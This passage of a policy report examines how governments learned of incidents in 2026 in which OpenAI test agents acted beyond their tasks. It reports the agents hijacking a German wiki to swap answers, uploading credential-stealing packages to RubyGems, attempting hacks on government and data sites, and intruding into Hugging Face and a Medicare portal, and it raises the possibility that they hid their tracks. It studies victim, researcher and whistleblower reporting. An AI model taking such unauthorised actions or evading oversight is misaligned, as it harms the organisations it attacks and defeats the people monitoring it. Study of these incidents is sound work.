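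Bores is probably right too. The bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 covered autonomous model behavior that no user had requested, and critical failures of a developer's technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require actual injury. The final act has California's narrower definition. It was not yet in force in July, so it could not have compelled anything.

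The original bill's 72-hour deadline might have made a bigger difference before the break-in. On 5 July OpenAI's responders knew that someone had taken over a server in its research environment. If that counted as a critical failure of controls, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI would first have had to conclude that the failure was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, and it restarted its cyber tests within two days.

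European law is less settled. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the reporting duty for general-purpose models is uncertain, and that regulators should interpret it in light of its purpose so that incidents like this one are reported.

### How much governments can rely on victims

This channel is fast when the victim notices the intrusion. Law enforcement heard about the Hugging Face incident no later than day five, while OpenAI could not have reported its own role before day nine. If NIS2-style deadlines applied and the victim monitored its alerts at weekends, officials could know within a day or two. But they might not be the right officials, since a local police force can do little with the information that an unknown AI system can break into companies on its own.

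Victims detect incidents independently of the developer, which is an advantage over self-reports, but they miss many intrusions and are bad at identifying who was responsible. The Hugging Face case suggests a partial remedy. A government agency that received the victim's report on 16 July could have asked the few companies with sufficiently capable models whether any of their agents had been active that weekend. OpenAI had just dealt with two alerts about its cyber tests, so the question might have saved several days.

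Reports from victims are politically among the easiest to obtain. NIS2 already exists, CIRCIA has passed Congress, and neither depends on agreement about what counts as an AI incident. Businesses object to the cost and to reporting one event to several agencies, but these objections are about forms and thresholds. A public report can also prompt other authorities to act. By late August the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

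Some harms have no single victim who could report them. If a medical chatbot gives slightly worse advice to a million people, each person sees at most a few odd answers, and the damage is visible only to someone who checks health statistics. Someone whose job application an AI system wrongly rejects may never learn that an AI system read it. Cyber-incident laws don't help in either case, because neither involves an intrusion.

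Near misses inside a developer have no outside victim either. The message board in May and the server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July harmed nobody outside the company, so there was nobody else to call the police. A warning in those weeks would have been more useful than one on 16 July, when the agents' intrusion was already over.

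## Researchers who found agent activity in public records

In September 2026 a few outside researchers began searching for traces of OpenAI's agents in records that anyone can read, such as the edit history of a wiki. Within a month they had found activity on dozens of sites, including some belonging to the US and Australian governments and the United Nations. Hardly any of it had done visible damage, so there was usually no victim to report it. Most of it was at least three months old by the time anyone looked.

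### From one German wiki to 55 websites

The search began with a message board that Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) described on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki service, most of them on DseWiki, a programming wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents working on timed web-search tasks had used it to swap answers. The site keeps old versions of its pages, so the researchers could read nearly all the posts, including those a moderator had deleted.

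A moderator was already cleaning up the wiki on 2 June, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, so The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* isn't quite right to report that nobody noticed until late August. Somebody at OpenAI seems to have noticed too. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, the agents stopped almost completely the next day, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI found the message board and probably shut the activity down. If so, it said nothing in public for 75 days. Its August report on the Hugging Face intrusion doesn't explicitly mention the wiki. After the researchers published, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

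Other people joined the search within hours, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes. By 9 September, Fortune (2026) had reported traces on 12 more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher.

One trail led to RubyGems, which distributes free code packages for the programming language Ruby. RubyGems noticed the attack straight away. On 12 May a member of its security team publicly announced a "major malicious attack", and the service stopped new sign-ups for four days. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but could not work out its purpose, since the packages were collecting information that UK councils already publish. Although RubyGems responded well, nobody knew for four months that the attacker was an AI company's software.

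On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a text detector classed the ones the researchers tested as entirely AI-written. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was most convinced by the fact that the packages were fetching the same sort of files as the wiki agents, in similar ways. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents*, reports that OpenAI then acknowledged the activity to the Wall Street Journal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI defended itself by saying the tasks themselves were benign.

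Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, searched the records of urlquery.net. This security service opens any web address a user submits and publishes a report of what the page did. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans that agents had apparently requested. The scans included three attempts to hack public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. All three attempts seem to have failed.

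Three days after Transluce released the data, Rowan Howard-Jones had found a fourth organisation in it, UN Trade and Development, and counted more than 16,500 scans of its statistics site (Rowan H-J, 2026, *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*). Staff at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, spent 48 hours examining the public evidence on the weekend of 26 September (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). They listed 55 websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Smalley (2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*).

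Transluce's second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 30 September 2026), added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request.

| Subject (publication date) | Public records | Period of activity | Amount | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (4 September) | Edit histories and access logs | 11 May to 2 July | About 18,000 posts | OpenAI confirmed it |
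| RubyGems (11 September) | Uploaded packages | 5 May to 18 June | Over 2,000 packages | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Three data providers (23 September) | urlquery.net | November 2025 to 16 September 2026 | About 30,000 scans | Firm for two of the three hacking attempts, weak before March |
| UN trade data (26 September) | urlquery.net and wiki logs | 13 April to 19 June | Over 16,500 scans | "Highly likely" |
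| US Education Department (30 September) | Arquivo.pt | 17 June | Over 200,000 requests | Over 10,000 requests carried an "oai" tag |
| Library and Archives Canada (30 September) | Arquivo.pt | 28 May and 9 June | 899 requests | Transluce does not confidently attribute it |
| 55 websites (1 October) | Scan records and web archives | March to 20 September | 55 websites | No outside expert had confirmed the findings at publication |

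### Old events, quick investigations

These researchers found the activity long after it happened, but very soon after somebody started looking. The last column below is based on the assumptions that each search began when the publication that seems to have prompted it came out, and that "late August" for the wiki means after August 20.

| Subject | Counted from | Days from event to publication | Days from start of search to publication |
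|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | First successful post, 24 May | 103 | 4 to 14 |
| RubyGems | Main wave of uploads, 11 May | 123 | 7 at most |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | First hacking attempt, 20 June | 95 | 19 at most |
| UN trade data | First scan, 13 April | 166 | 3 at most |
| US Education Department | Hacking attempt, 17 June | 105 | 7 at most |
| 55 websites | First activity, March | About 200 | 2, for the initial findings |

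So the delay came almost entirely from the months when nobody was searching. Transluce's first report supports this, because some of the activity it describes took place on 16 September, seven days before publication. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, also noted that the agents might still have been active in recent weeks. Because the researchers were already reading the scan records, they found new activity about as quickly as a developer would have had to report it under a 5-day or 15-day deadline, and they didn't need the developer to discover it first.

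On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education's website of civil rights data about schools. One was a crude hacking attempt, which failed. The agents appear to have been answering a question from a public test of web-search ability, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment.

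Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. It found the case while following up its report of 23 September, so the detection lag was probably at least 98 days and the notification lag at most two days. The receiver lag was short. The New York Times ran the story the same day, and a department spokesperson told the paper that the department had observed no impact on its services. The department may have responded quickly more because a journalist called than because of any official procedure.

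The researchers may not have been the department's only source. OpenAI acknowledged on 25 September that its agents had behaved badly on several government sites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026), citing the Times, reports that OpenAI learned of the activity long after it happened. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems, according to DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026).

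The archive captured the requests on 17 June, the day they were made. If captures were visible at once, someone checking the archive every week for bursts of traffic to government sites would have seen this one by 24 June. Allowing the same two days for the notice, they could have told the department by 26 June, 91 days sooner. They would not have known in June that "oai" tags pointed to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, because the wiki had not yet been discovered. But the department could have investigated 200,000 odd requests without knowing who sent them.

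### Why outsiders could see the activity, and what they missed

The agents did much of their work through public services that routinely keep records. A wiki saves old versions of its pages, a package library has to show its packages, and urlquery.net exists to publish scans. These records didn't depend on OpenAI's cooperation. The researchers also didn't have to show that their findings met a legal definition before publishing them.

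Identifying agent activity became much easier once OpenAI had confirmed one set of agents, because researchers could compare new traces with known ones. For the UN site, Howard-Jones found that agents had posted on another wiki the exact addresses used in two scans, 40 minutes after the second scan. Of the 54 internet addresses behind those and other UN-related wiki visits, 45 had also been used to edit DseWiki. Such overlap is much better evidence than a name in a label, which anybody can type.

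The Australian case shows how researchers can help because they aren't bound by a developer's disclosure thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds delayed its notice to the Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September. Transluce published its account of the failed hacking attempts on 23 September. Given the time zones, the two came within about a day of each other, and an agency that relied on Transluce would have learned of the attempts no later than one that waited for OpenAI.

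But Transluce's report does not list the more serious intrusion into the Medicare portal, which came to light only because OpenAI reviewed its own logs. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations by 26 September, nearly twice as many as the 55 on Asymmetric's list. The two lists might not overlap, so public records could have missed well over half of the affected organisations.

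Some activity never leaves a public trace. An agent that connects to a site directly appears only in that site's private logs, and urlquery.net lets users keep scans private. Majid and colleagues also found that some records had been erased or were inaccessible, so they could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric, told the Financial Times that the agents might have been covering their tracks deliberately. The public evidence can't show whether they were, because only OpenAI has the agents' written reasoning, which could explain what they were trying to do.

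Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether an attack worked. RubyGems agents tried to steal users' credentials through a flaw that the service independently fixed in July. The RubyGems team reviewed its systems and found no sign that anyone had succeeded, but Kitts and colleagues say they can't rule it out. OpenAI could presumably check its own records.

Every confirmed case here involves OpenAI. That may reflect a real difference between companies, but researchers who search for "oai" tags and for the habits of known OpenAI agents will mostly find OpenAI agents. The same archives could contain unnoticed activity from another developer's swarm that left no name, so the absence of other companies from these reports is not evidence that their agents behaved well.

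### Getting a finding to an official

Security researchers have an established process for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the responsible organisation privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days) and then publishes. Since 2020, CISA has required US federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy that includes where outsiders can send reports and a commitment not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy in good faith.

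The routine doesn't suit agent incidents well. It is designed for flaws that somebody can repair, but the agent activity at the Education Department had already ended in June. It is also designed for cases with one responsible organisation, while a researcher who finds an agent probing a government site has at least two to tell, the agency and the developer. The routine doesn't include notifying the officials who oversee AI. Transluce contacted the department. Howard-Jones published first, and OpenAI said afterwards that it had contacted the UN and offered a briefing.

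Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI needs its own system for outside testers to report flaws in a company's model, such as a way to make it produce dangerous material. They proposed a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept more than conventional security bugs, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it affects. The shared infrastructure matters most for governments, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. A proposed database of AI flaws at NIST, the US standards agency, could provide part of that infrastructure.

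The paper also calls for companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, written in 2024 by many of the same people, had proposed this along with a promise not to suspend the accounts of good-faith researchers. The main legal worry in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers. The Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop companies from suing.

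The researchers of September 2026 faced some legal risk, though probably little, since they mostly read what websites had already published. According to Fortune, Vanderbilt University's public visitor statistics contained one person's access key to an FBI crime database. Anyone who copies such a log holds someone else's credentials, and a researcher who tried the key to see whether it still worked would be in a much weaker legal position. Von Arx and colleagues removed personal information before they released the wiki data. A safe harbour for people who test models would not obviously protect people who copy logs, so a government that wants researchers to keep finding incidents this way should ask for one that covers both.

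### What developers can say against it

A developer's most obvious worry is wrong attribution. Anyone can upload a package with "oai" in its name, including a criminal who wants OpenAI blamed. So far the researchers' record is good. OpenAI has confirmed the wiki and RubyGems findings, and Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N.* (2026) reports that the UN agency heard from OpenAI about the activity on its site. Transluce also declined to blame OpenAI for the Canadian requests, although they looked similar. But the activity was unusually easy to attribute because the agents kept leaving the company's name on their work. The next case could be harder, and a false accusation against a company with foreign rivals could do serious harm.

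OpenAI objects mostly to exaggeration. It told the Financial Times that much of the activity Asymmetric found involved "routine research tasks" using public information, which is largely true. Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, said the UN case came close to hacking but amounted to very aggressive data collection, and Transluce calls the hacking attempts it found minor. Headlines about attacks on 55 organisations would mislead a minister. Even so, an agent that tries to break into a website because it can't find a school statistic deserves an official's attention, and it is worrying partly because the task was harmless.

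The strongest objection is that the researchers published too early. The Education Department heard from Transluce on the same day that it read about the activity in the newspaper. Datasets of agent activity can also teach other people the agents' methods, and they may contain credentials. On the other hand, the activity was months old, and open data allowed Howard-Jones to find the UN case in three days. Some of the activity might also have been continuing, which is a reason not to wait 90 days. A sensible compromise would be to tell affected agencies at once and publish about a week later, with the methods and credentials removed.

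Developers can fairly add that outsiders lack context, but in the wiki case OpenAI had the context for months and didn't share it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, says the company also left the wiki out of the material available to the outside investigators it had invited, and concludes that disclosure of such events must be mandatory.

### How the channel scores

Governments learned of incidents slowly in 2026. The Education Department heard from Transluce after 100 days, and the Australian government heard from OpenAI after 92, even though OpenAI had complete logs and a large security team. Transluce was nearly as fast with only fragmentary records. If somebody searched the same archives continuously, the delay could fall to days for activity that leaves a public trace.

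This channel is as independent of the developer as any could be, and it can expose a developer's decision to stay silent, as it apparently did with the wiki. False alarms have been rare so far. Its main weakness is coverage, so a government could conclude very little from a month in which researchers found nothing. Coverage will probably get worse, because site owners have good reason to close the services that agents abused, and researchers would lose their easiest clues if agents used less revealing labels or hid better.

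This channel is politically the easiest to keep open because it already exists and needs no new law. Asymmetric's investigation took a weekend. Within days of the findings, UN Trade and Development called for mandatory reporting, and Fortune (2026) reports that one politician promised hearings if the Democrats won the House of Representatives in November. But the channel relies on volunteers, who had no duty to read those logs in June and will move on to something else. A government could pay a small team to watch public archives for agent activity on its own websites, which would cost very little compared with a national cybersecurity budget.

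## Employees who report

The outside researchers had to infer from fragments what OpenAI's staff could look up. An engineer at a developer can open the logs, knows which model was running and may have been present when a manager dismissed an alert as unimportant. If she can tell an official without losing her job, the government no longer has to wait for the company's determination. SB 53 tries to make that possible for some employees and some dangers.

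### What SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower law already forbade employers in every industry to retaliate against employees who told a government agency about conduct they had reasonable cause to believe was illegal. SB 53 made this protection more useful at AI companies by placing new legal duties on them. A frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident now breaks the law, so any of its employees can report the failure. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this widening of what staff can report as the law's main success. At large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, employees can also report materially false statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow the safety framework that the company must publish.

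SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. But the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk applies here too, so the harm she fears must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

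She may take such a warning to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list, although the company's own incident reports go there. An employee can still report a violation of law to that office, because the general whistleblower law covers reports to any government agency.

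Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or violating SB 53. The company has to update the employee every month on its investigation and give its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must tell staff about these rights, with a written notice each year that employees acknowledge. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI as publicly known to be a large frontier developer. There are probably more by now.

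The California Legislature's *SB 53* lets an employee who suffers retaliation sue for damages and ask a court to halt the retaliation while the case continues. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, she can also recover her attorney's fees.

The state's own penalty is much weaker, at no more than $10,000 per violation. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, July 2026), a guide for the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites self-reported data putting median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 of equity a year. The maximum fine is therefore only 3% to 4% of the year's equity one engineer might lose, so any deterrence has to come from the lawsuit.

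### Who falls outside it

Contractors are the largest gap in legal protection. Frontier companies often hire them to look for weaknesses in models by attacking them and to run safety evaluations, jobs in which people come across alarming behaviour. Neither SB 53 nor the general law protects them, although LawAI thinks a contractor working full-time for one company might persuade a court that she was an employee. The same laws don't protect staff of outside evaluation firms, or employees whose contracts fall under another state's or country's law. An engineer in a London office, for example, would have to rely on British rules.

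It is also unclear who counts as a "covered employee". The term could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that the courts may have to decide. One merit of the restriction is that the people it covers are likely to understand the subject. But an engineer who maintains the servers may be the first to notice something strange on them, and she can't be sure that the law covers her.

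New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects someone who reports a substantial danger to even one person. Under SB 53, a covered employee who foresees 49 deaths but no violation of the law has no clear right to tell the state.

### A dismissed alert on a Friday night

Suppose an engineer is on call at a large developer in San Francisco. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, a monitoring tool flags agents from an internal test that are sending traffic to another company's servers. The senior colleague on duty decides that the traffic is harmless and lets the test run, much as OpenAI's staff did after an alert on 27 June, but the engineer thinks he is wrong.

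The obvious violation, failing to report a critical safety incident, hasn't happened yet. The company has 15 days from discovery, so it can't be late until the Saturday two weeks later. If the agents put people at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, and the employee could report the company for not reporting from 9 p.m. on Saturday. If the agents are only copying data, there may never be a critical safety incident to report.

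She can make two other arguments without waiting for a deadline to pass. If she is a covered employee, she can say that the agents are out of control and pose a catastrophic danger, as long as she reasonably believes the harm could be that large. Or she can check the company's published framework, which SB 53 requires to cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the framework promises that staff will pause a test after this kind of alert, her colleague has broken that promise, and any employee could report that as a violation of law. Few engineers will work this out quickly without a lawyer.

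| Whom she tells | If she is a covered employee | If she isn't | When an official could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager, or a colleague with authority to fix the problem | Protected | Protected if she reports a violation of law | Only if the company tells one |
| The anonymous internal channel | Protected | Probably protected if she reports a violation of law | Only if the company tells one |
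| The FBI or another federal authority | Protected | Protected if she reports a violation of law | That night |
| The Attorney General's hotline | Protected | Protected if she reports a violation of law | No set time |
| The Office of Emergency Services | Protected if she reports a violation of law | Protected if she reports a violation of law | No set time |
| The company under attack, an outside evaluator or a journalist | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Only if they pass it on |

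The last row is the most troubling because the security staff of the company under attack could stop the intrusion soonest, but SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who calls them.

The Attorney General's staff must refer calls to the hotline to the appropriate authority, but LawAI mentions no deadline. If they hear her message on Monday morning and refer it within a day, an official who understands AI would learn of the problem on Tuesday. An intrusion as long as the one at Hugging Face, about 58 hours, would have ended at 7 a.m. on Monday.

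A call to the FBI could be much faster, but the agent who takes it would need to understand what she is describing and know whom to wake. The official's powers are also uncertain. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An official could help most that night by telephoning the developer's management and warning the company under attack, neither of which requires special powers.

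### The European tool and the bills in Congress

The European Commission opened a whistleblower tool for its AI Office in November 2025. It takes anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act and lets officials ask the sender follow-up questions without learning their identity. But the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, has covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, so people who used the tool in its first eight months were not fully protected. To be protected, an insider who used it in June to report the agents on the German wiki would have needed to show that the report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as data protection.

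The directive's protections are broader than SB 53's. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, and it covers reports of breaches that are very likely but have not happened yet. It also protects relatives who work in the same field, which LawAI thinks would matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. It protects people who go to the press in some cases of imminent danger to the public. However, it operates through the national laws of EU member states, so an engineer employed in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it.

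Ganz and Koch praise the directive for requiring authorities to acknowledge a report within 7 days and give substantive feedback within three months. They argue that people mostly stay silent because they expect nothing to happen, and that deadlines help. But these deadlines are for answering the whistleblower, and a government that took the full three months to decide what to do would match the 92 days of the Medicare case.

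In the United States, the strongest proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system;
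- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The third item fits the Friday night engineer almost exactly. She would be reporting a poor response to a danger, and she wouldn't have to estimate how many people might die or identify a law the company had broken. She could go to a regulator, the police or a member of Congress. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Labor Department, and take the case to a federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, along with damages and double back pay.

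The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, with Chuck Grassley listed first, but it hasn't become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described this as the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the defence bill had passed the House and the Senate's armed services committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), so Congress still had to agree on a final version.

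In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also released a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, as a draft for comment. Its whistleblower section looks narrower. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes protection for employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law", with the same double back pay, and doesn't mention dangers that are still legal. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed at the development of AI models. That would probably remove most of what SB 53 lets employees report, although staff could report a company that broke the draft's own 15-day and 24-hour rules for incidents. Contractors would be better off than they are in California today, but a safety researcher worried about a danger that breaks no law could be worse off. ArentFox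 Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expect the draft to fail.

### What insiders have done so far

Agencies keep tips confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often employees have told a government about an AI incident. No published account of the Medicare, Hugging Face or wiki incidents credits an employee with alerting officials. The best-known formal complaint predates those incidents and was about confidentiality agreements. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI insiders had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's agreements, which they said illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

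Insiders have been much more willing to speak publicly about AI in general than to report specific incidents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that 1,293 employees of frontier companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking for an international capacity to pace the automation of AI research. In September, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that AI could become too powerful to control. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he would testify to the city council on 5 October at its speaker's request. Such warnings can change the politics, but officials can't learn from them that a particular agent is inside a particular server. For most of the people involved, giving such warnings is also less risky than reporting an employer. Anthropic employees who signed the July statement, for example, did so alongside their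 chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The risk became more visible that autumn, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company wrote on X that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers disagree. Korbak was a point of contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He says the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job.

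OpenAI has published few details, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 might not help them much. METR isn't a government authority or a colleague, so the law doesn't protect talking to it. The researchers would probably have to show that OpenAI punished them for something else they had said, for instance to a manager. Ganz and Koch had warned in July about a related problem they call "duty speech". When raising safety concerns is part of someone's job, her employer can argue that she was only doing her work and that whistleblower law doesn't apply.

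The three researchers wrote that the dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety at the company. Koch (2026) and two co-authors say in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that the case shows companies will share only what suits them. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative and is not neutral, but colleagues who watched the dismissals could easily have drawn the same lesson. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

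### What fraud cases suggest

The best data on how wrongdoing comes to light are about fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traced who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

The prospect of a reward made a large difference. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where those who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said that as a result they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Neither the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nor Ganz and Koch's guide offers informants a reward. The fraud evidence suggests that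 this is a mistake, though a reward big enough to matter to someone with millions in AI shares would be expensive.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about fraud cases they have investigated. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases in 138 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, over three times as many as any other method, and about half of the tips came from employees. A typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it.

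Advocates sometimes overstate what such figures show. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These numbers match the association's 2016 survey, but its 39.1% figure covers tips of every kind, including those from customers and suppliers. The survey also didn't measure how much legal protection contributed. Members choose which cases to submit and can submit only frauds that were detected, so the survey can't show how often insiders stay silent.

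Even the sound figures on fraud are a poor guide to agent incidents, mainly because agent incidents can end much sooner. An accountant who spends three months collecting evidence and finding a lawyer can still cut a year-long fraud short, but an engineer who takes three days to decide whether to report may find that the incident is already over. Fraud also tends to leave many people with suspicions, such as clerks, salespeople and suppliers, while perhaps five people see an alert from a test environment. But those five people didn't plan the incident, and they may find it easier to report a machine's behaviour than to accuse a colleague of theft, at least until somebody has covered that behaviour up.

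### Secrets, retaliation and mistakes

Companies have good reasons for confidentiality agreements, since a report about an agent could contain model details that competitors or foreign intelligence services want. But companies have also used these agreements to stop criticism. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, even though this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

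SB 53 forbids contracts and policies that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and the federal bill would prevent employees from signing away the rights it grants. Since 2016 federal law has also given people immunity when they disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence in order to report a suspected violation of law. This answers most of the companies' worry, because the secret goes to a government rather than a rival. But as with similar protections, an employee can't be sure the immunity applies if the danger breaks no law, and a company could threaten to sue her over the document an official most needs to see.

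Anonymity offers limited protection. If three people were on call when the alert arrived, the company can guess who reported the incident. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an internal whistleblower, and that it doesn't require confidentiality from the authorities who receive outside reports. Foreign employees have more to lose, because they can lose their visas if they are dismissed. Ganz and Koch propose letting them stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported took place.

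Companies can also fairly object that one employee knows only part of what happened. The engineer may not know that another team has already contained the agents or that the traffic was part of the test. Protecting only reports based on a reasonable belief filters out some bad ones. An official can check the rest by asking the company, and having to ask is a much smaller problem than missing a real intrusion. LawAI also notes that developers can prevent needless reports by telling staff when they have notified the state. A mistaken report would do serious damage mainly if the official made it public before checking.

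### How much warning an employee could give

An employee's report can eliminate the delay while a company deliberates, but not the delay before anyone there notices the incident. If an OpenAI employee had written to the Australian government on 12 August, when the company had documented the Medicare entry, she would have saved at most 29 of the 92 days. It is also doubtful that California's law protects reports to a foreign government.

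The German wiki incident is a better argument for this channel. If OpenAI found the agents' message board on 21 June, as the outside researchers infer, an employee could have told officials up to 75 days before the researchers made it public. SB 53 probably wouldn't have clearly protected that employee, because agents swapping answers on a neglected wiki don't obviously threaten 50 lives.

The great strength of employee reports is that the person reporting usually knows whose model was involved. Employees can decide for themselves what to report, but they rely on the company's monitoring tools, so they miss whatever those tools miss. Reporting also takes courage. If a government hears nothing from employees, it can't tell whether there was no incident, nobody noticed one, or those who noticed were afraid to report it. Fear has become a more plausible explanation since the October dismissals.

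Whistleblower protection costs little and has sponsors from both parties, and part of it is already law in California and the EU. The most useful improvements for California would be fairly small. The legislature could protect contractors, let any employee report a substantial danger without having to show a minimum number of casualties, and protect people who directly warn a company under attack. It could also require the hotline to be staffed outside business hours by someone with technical knowledge.

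## Reporting lines open to anyone

Employees can report only what they learn at work, and many risk their jobs by reporting it. SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to run a reporting line that anyone may use, so a wiki moderator has the same formal right to report an AI incident as OpenAI does. But the office doesn't have to read what the public sends, and the law gives it no power to make a company answer questions.

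### California's form

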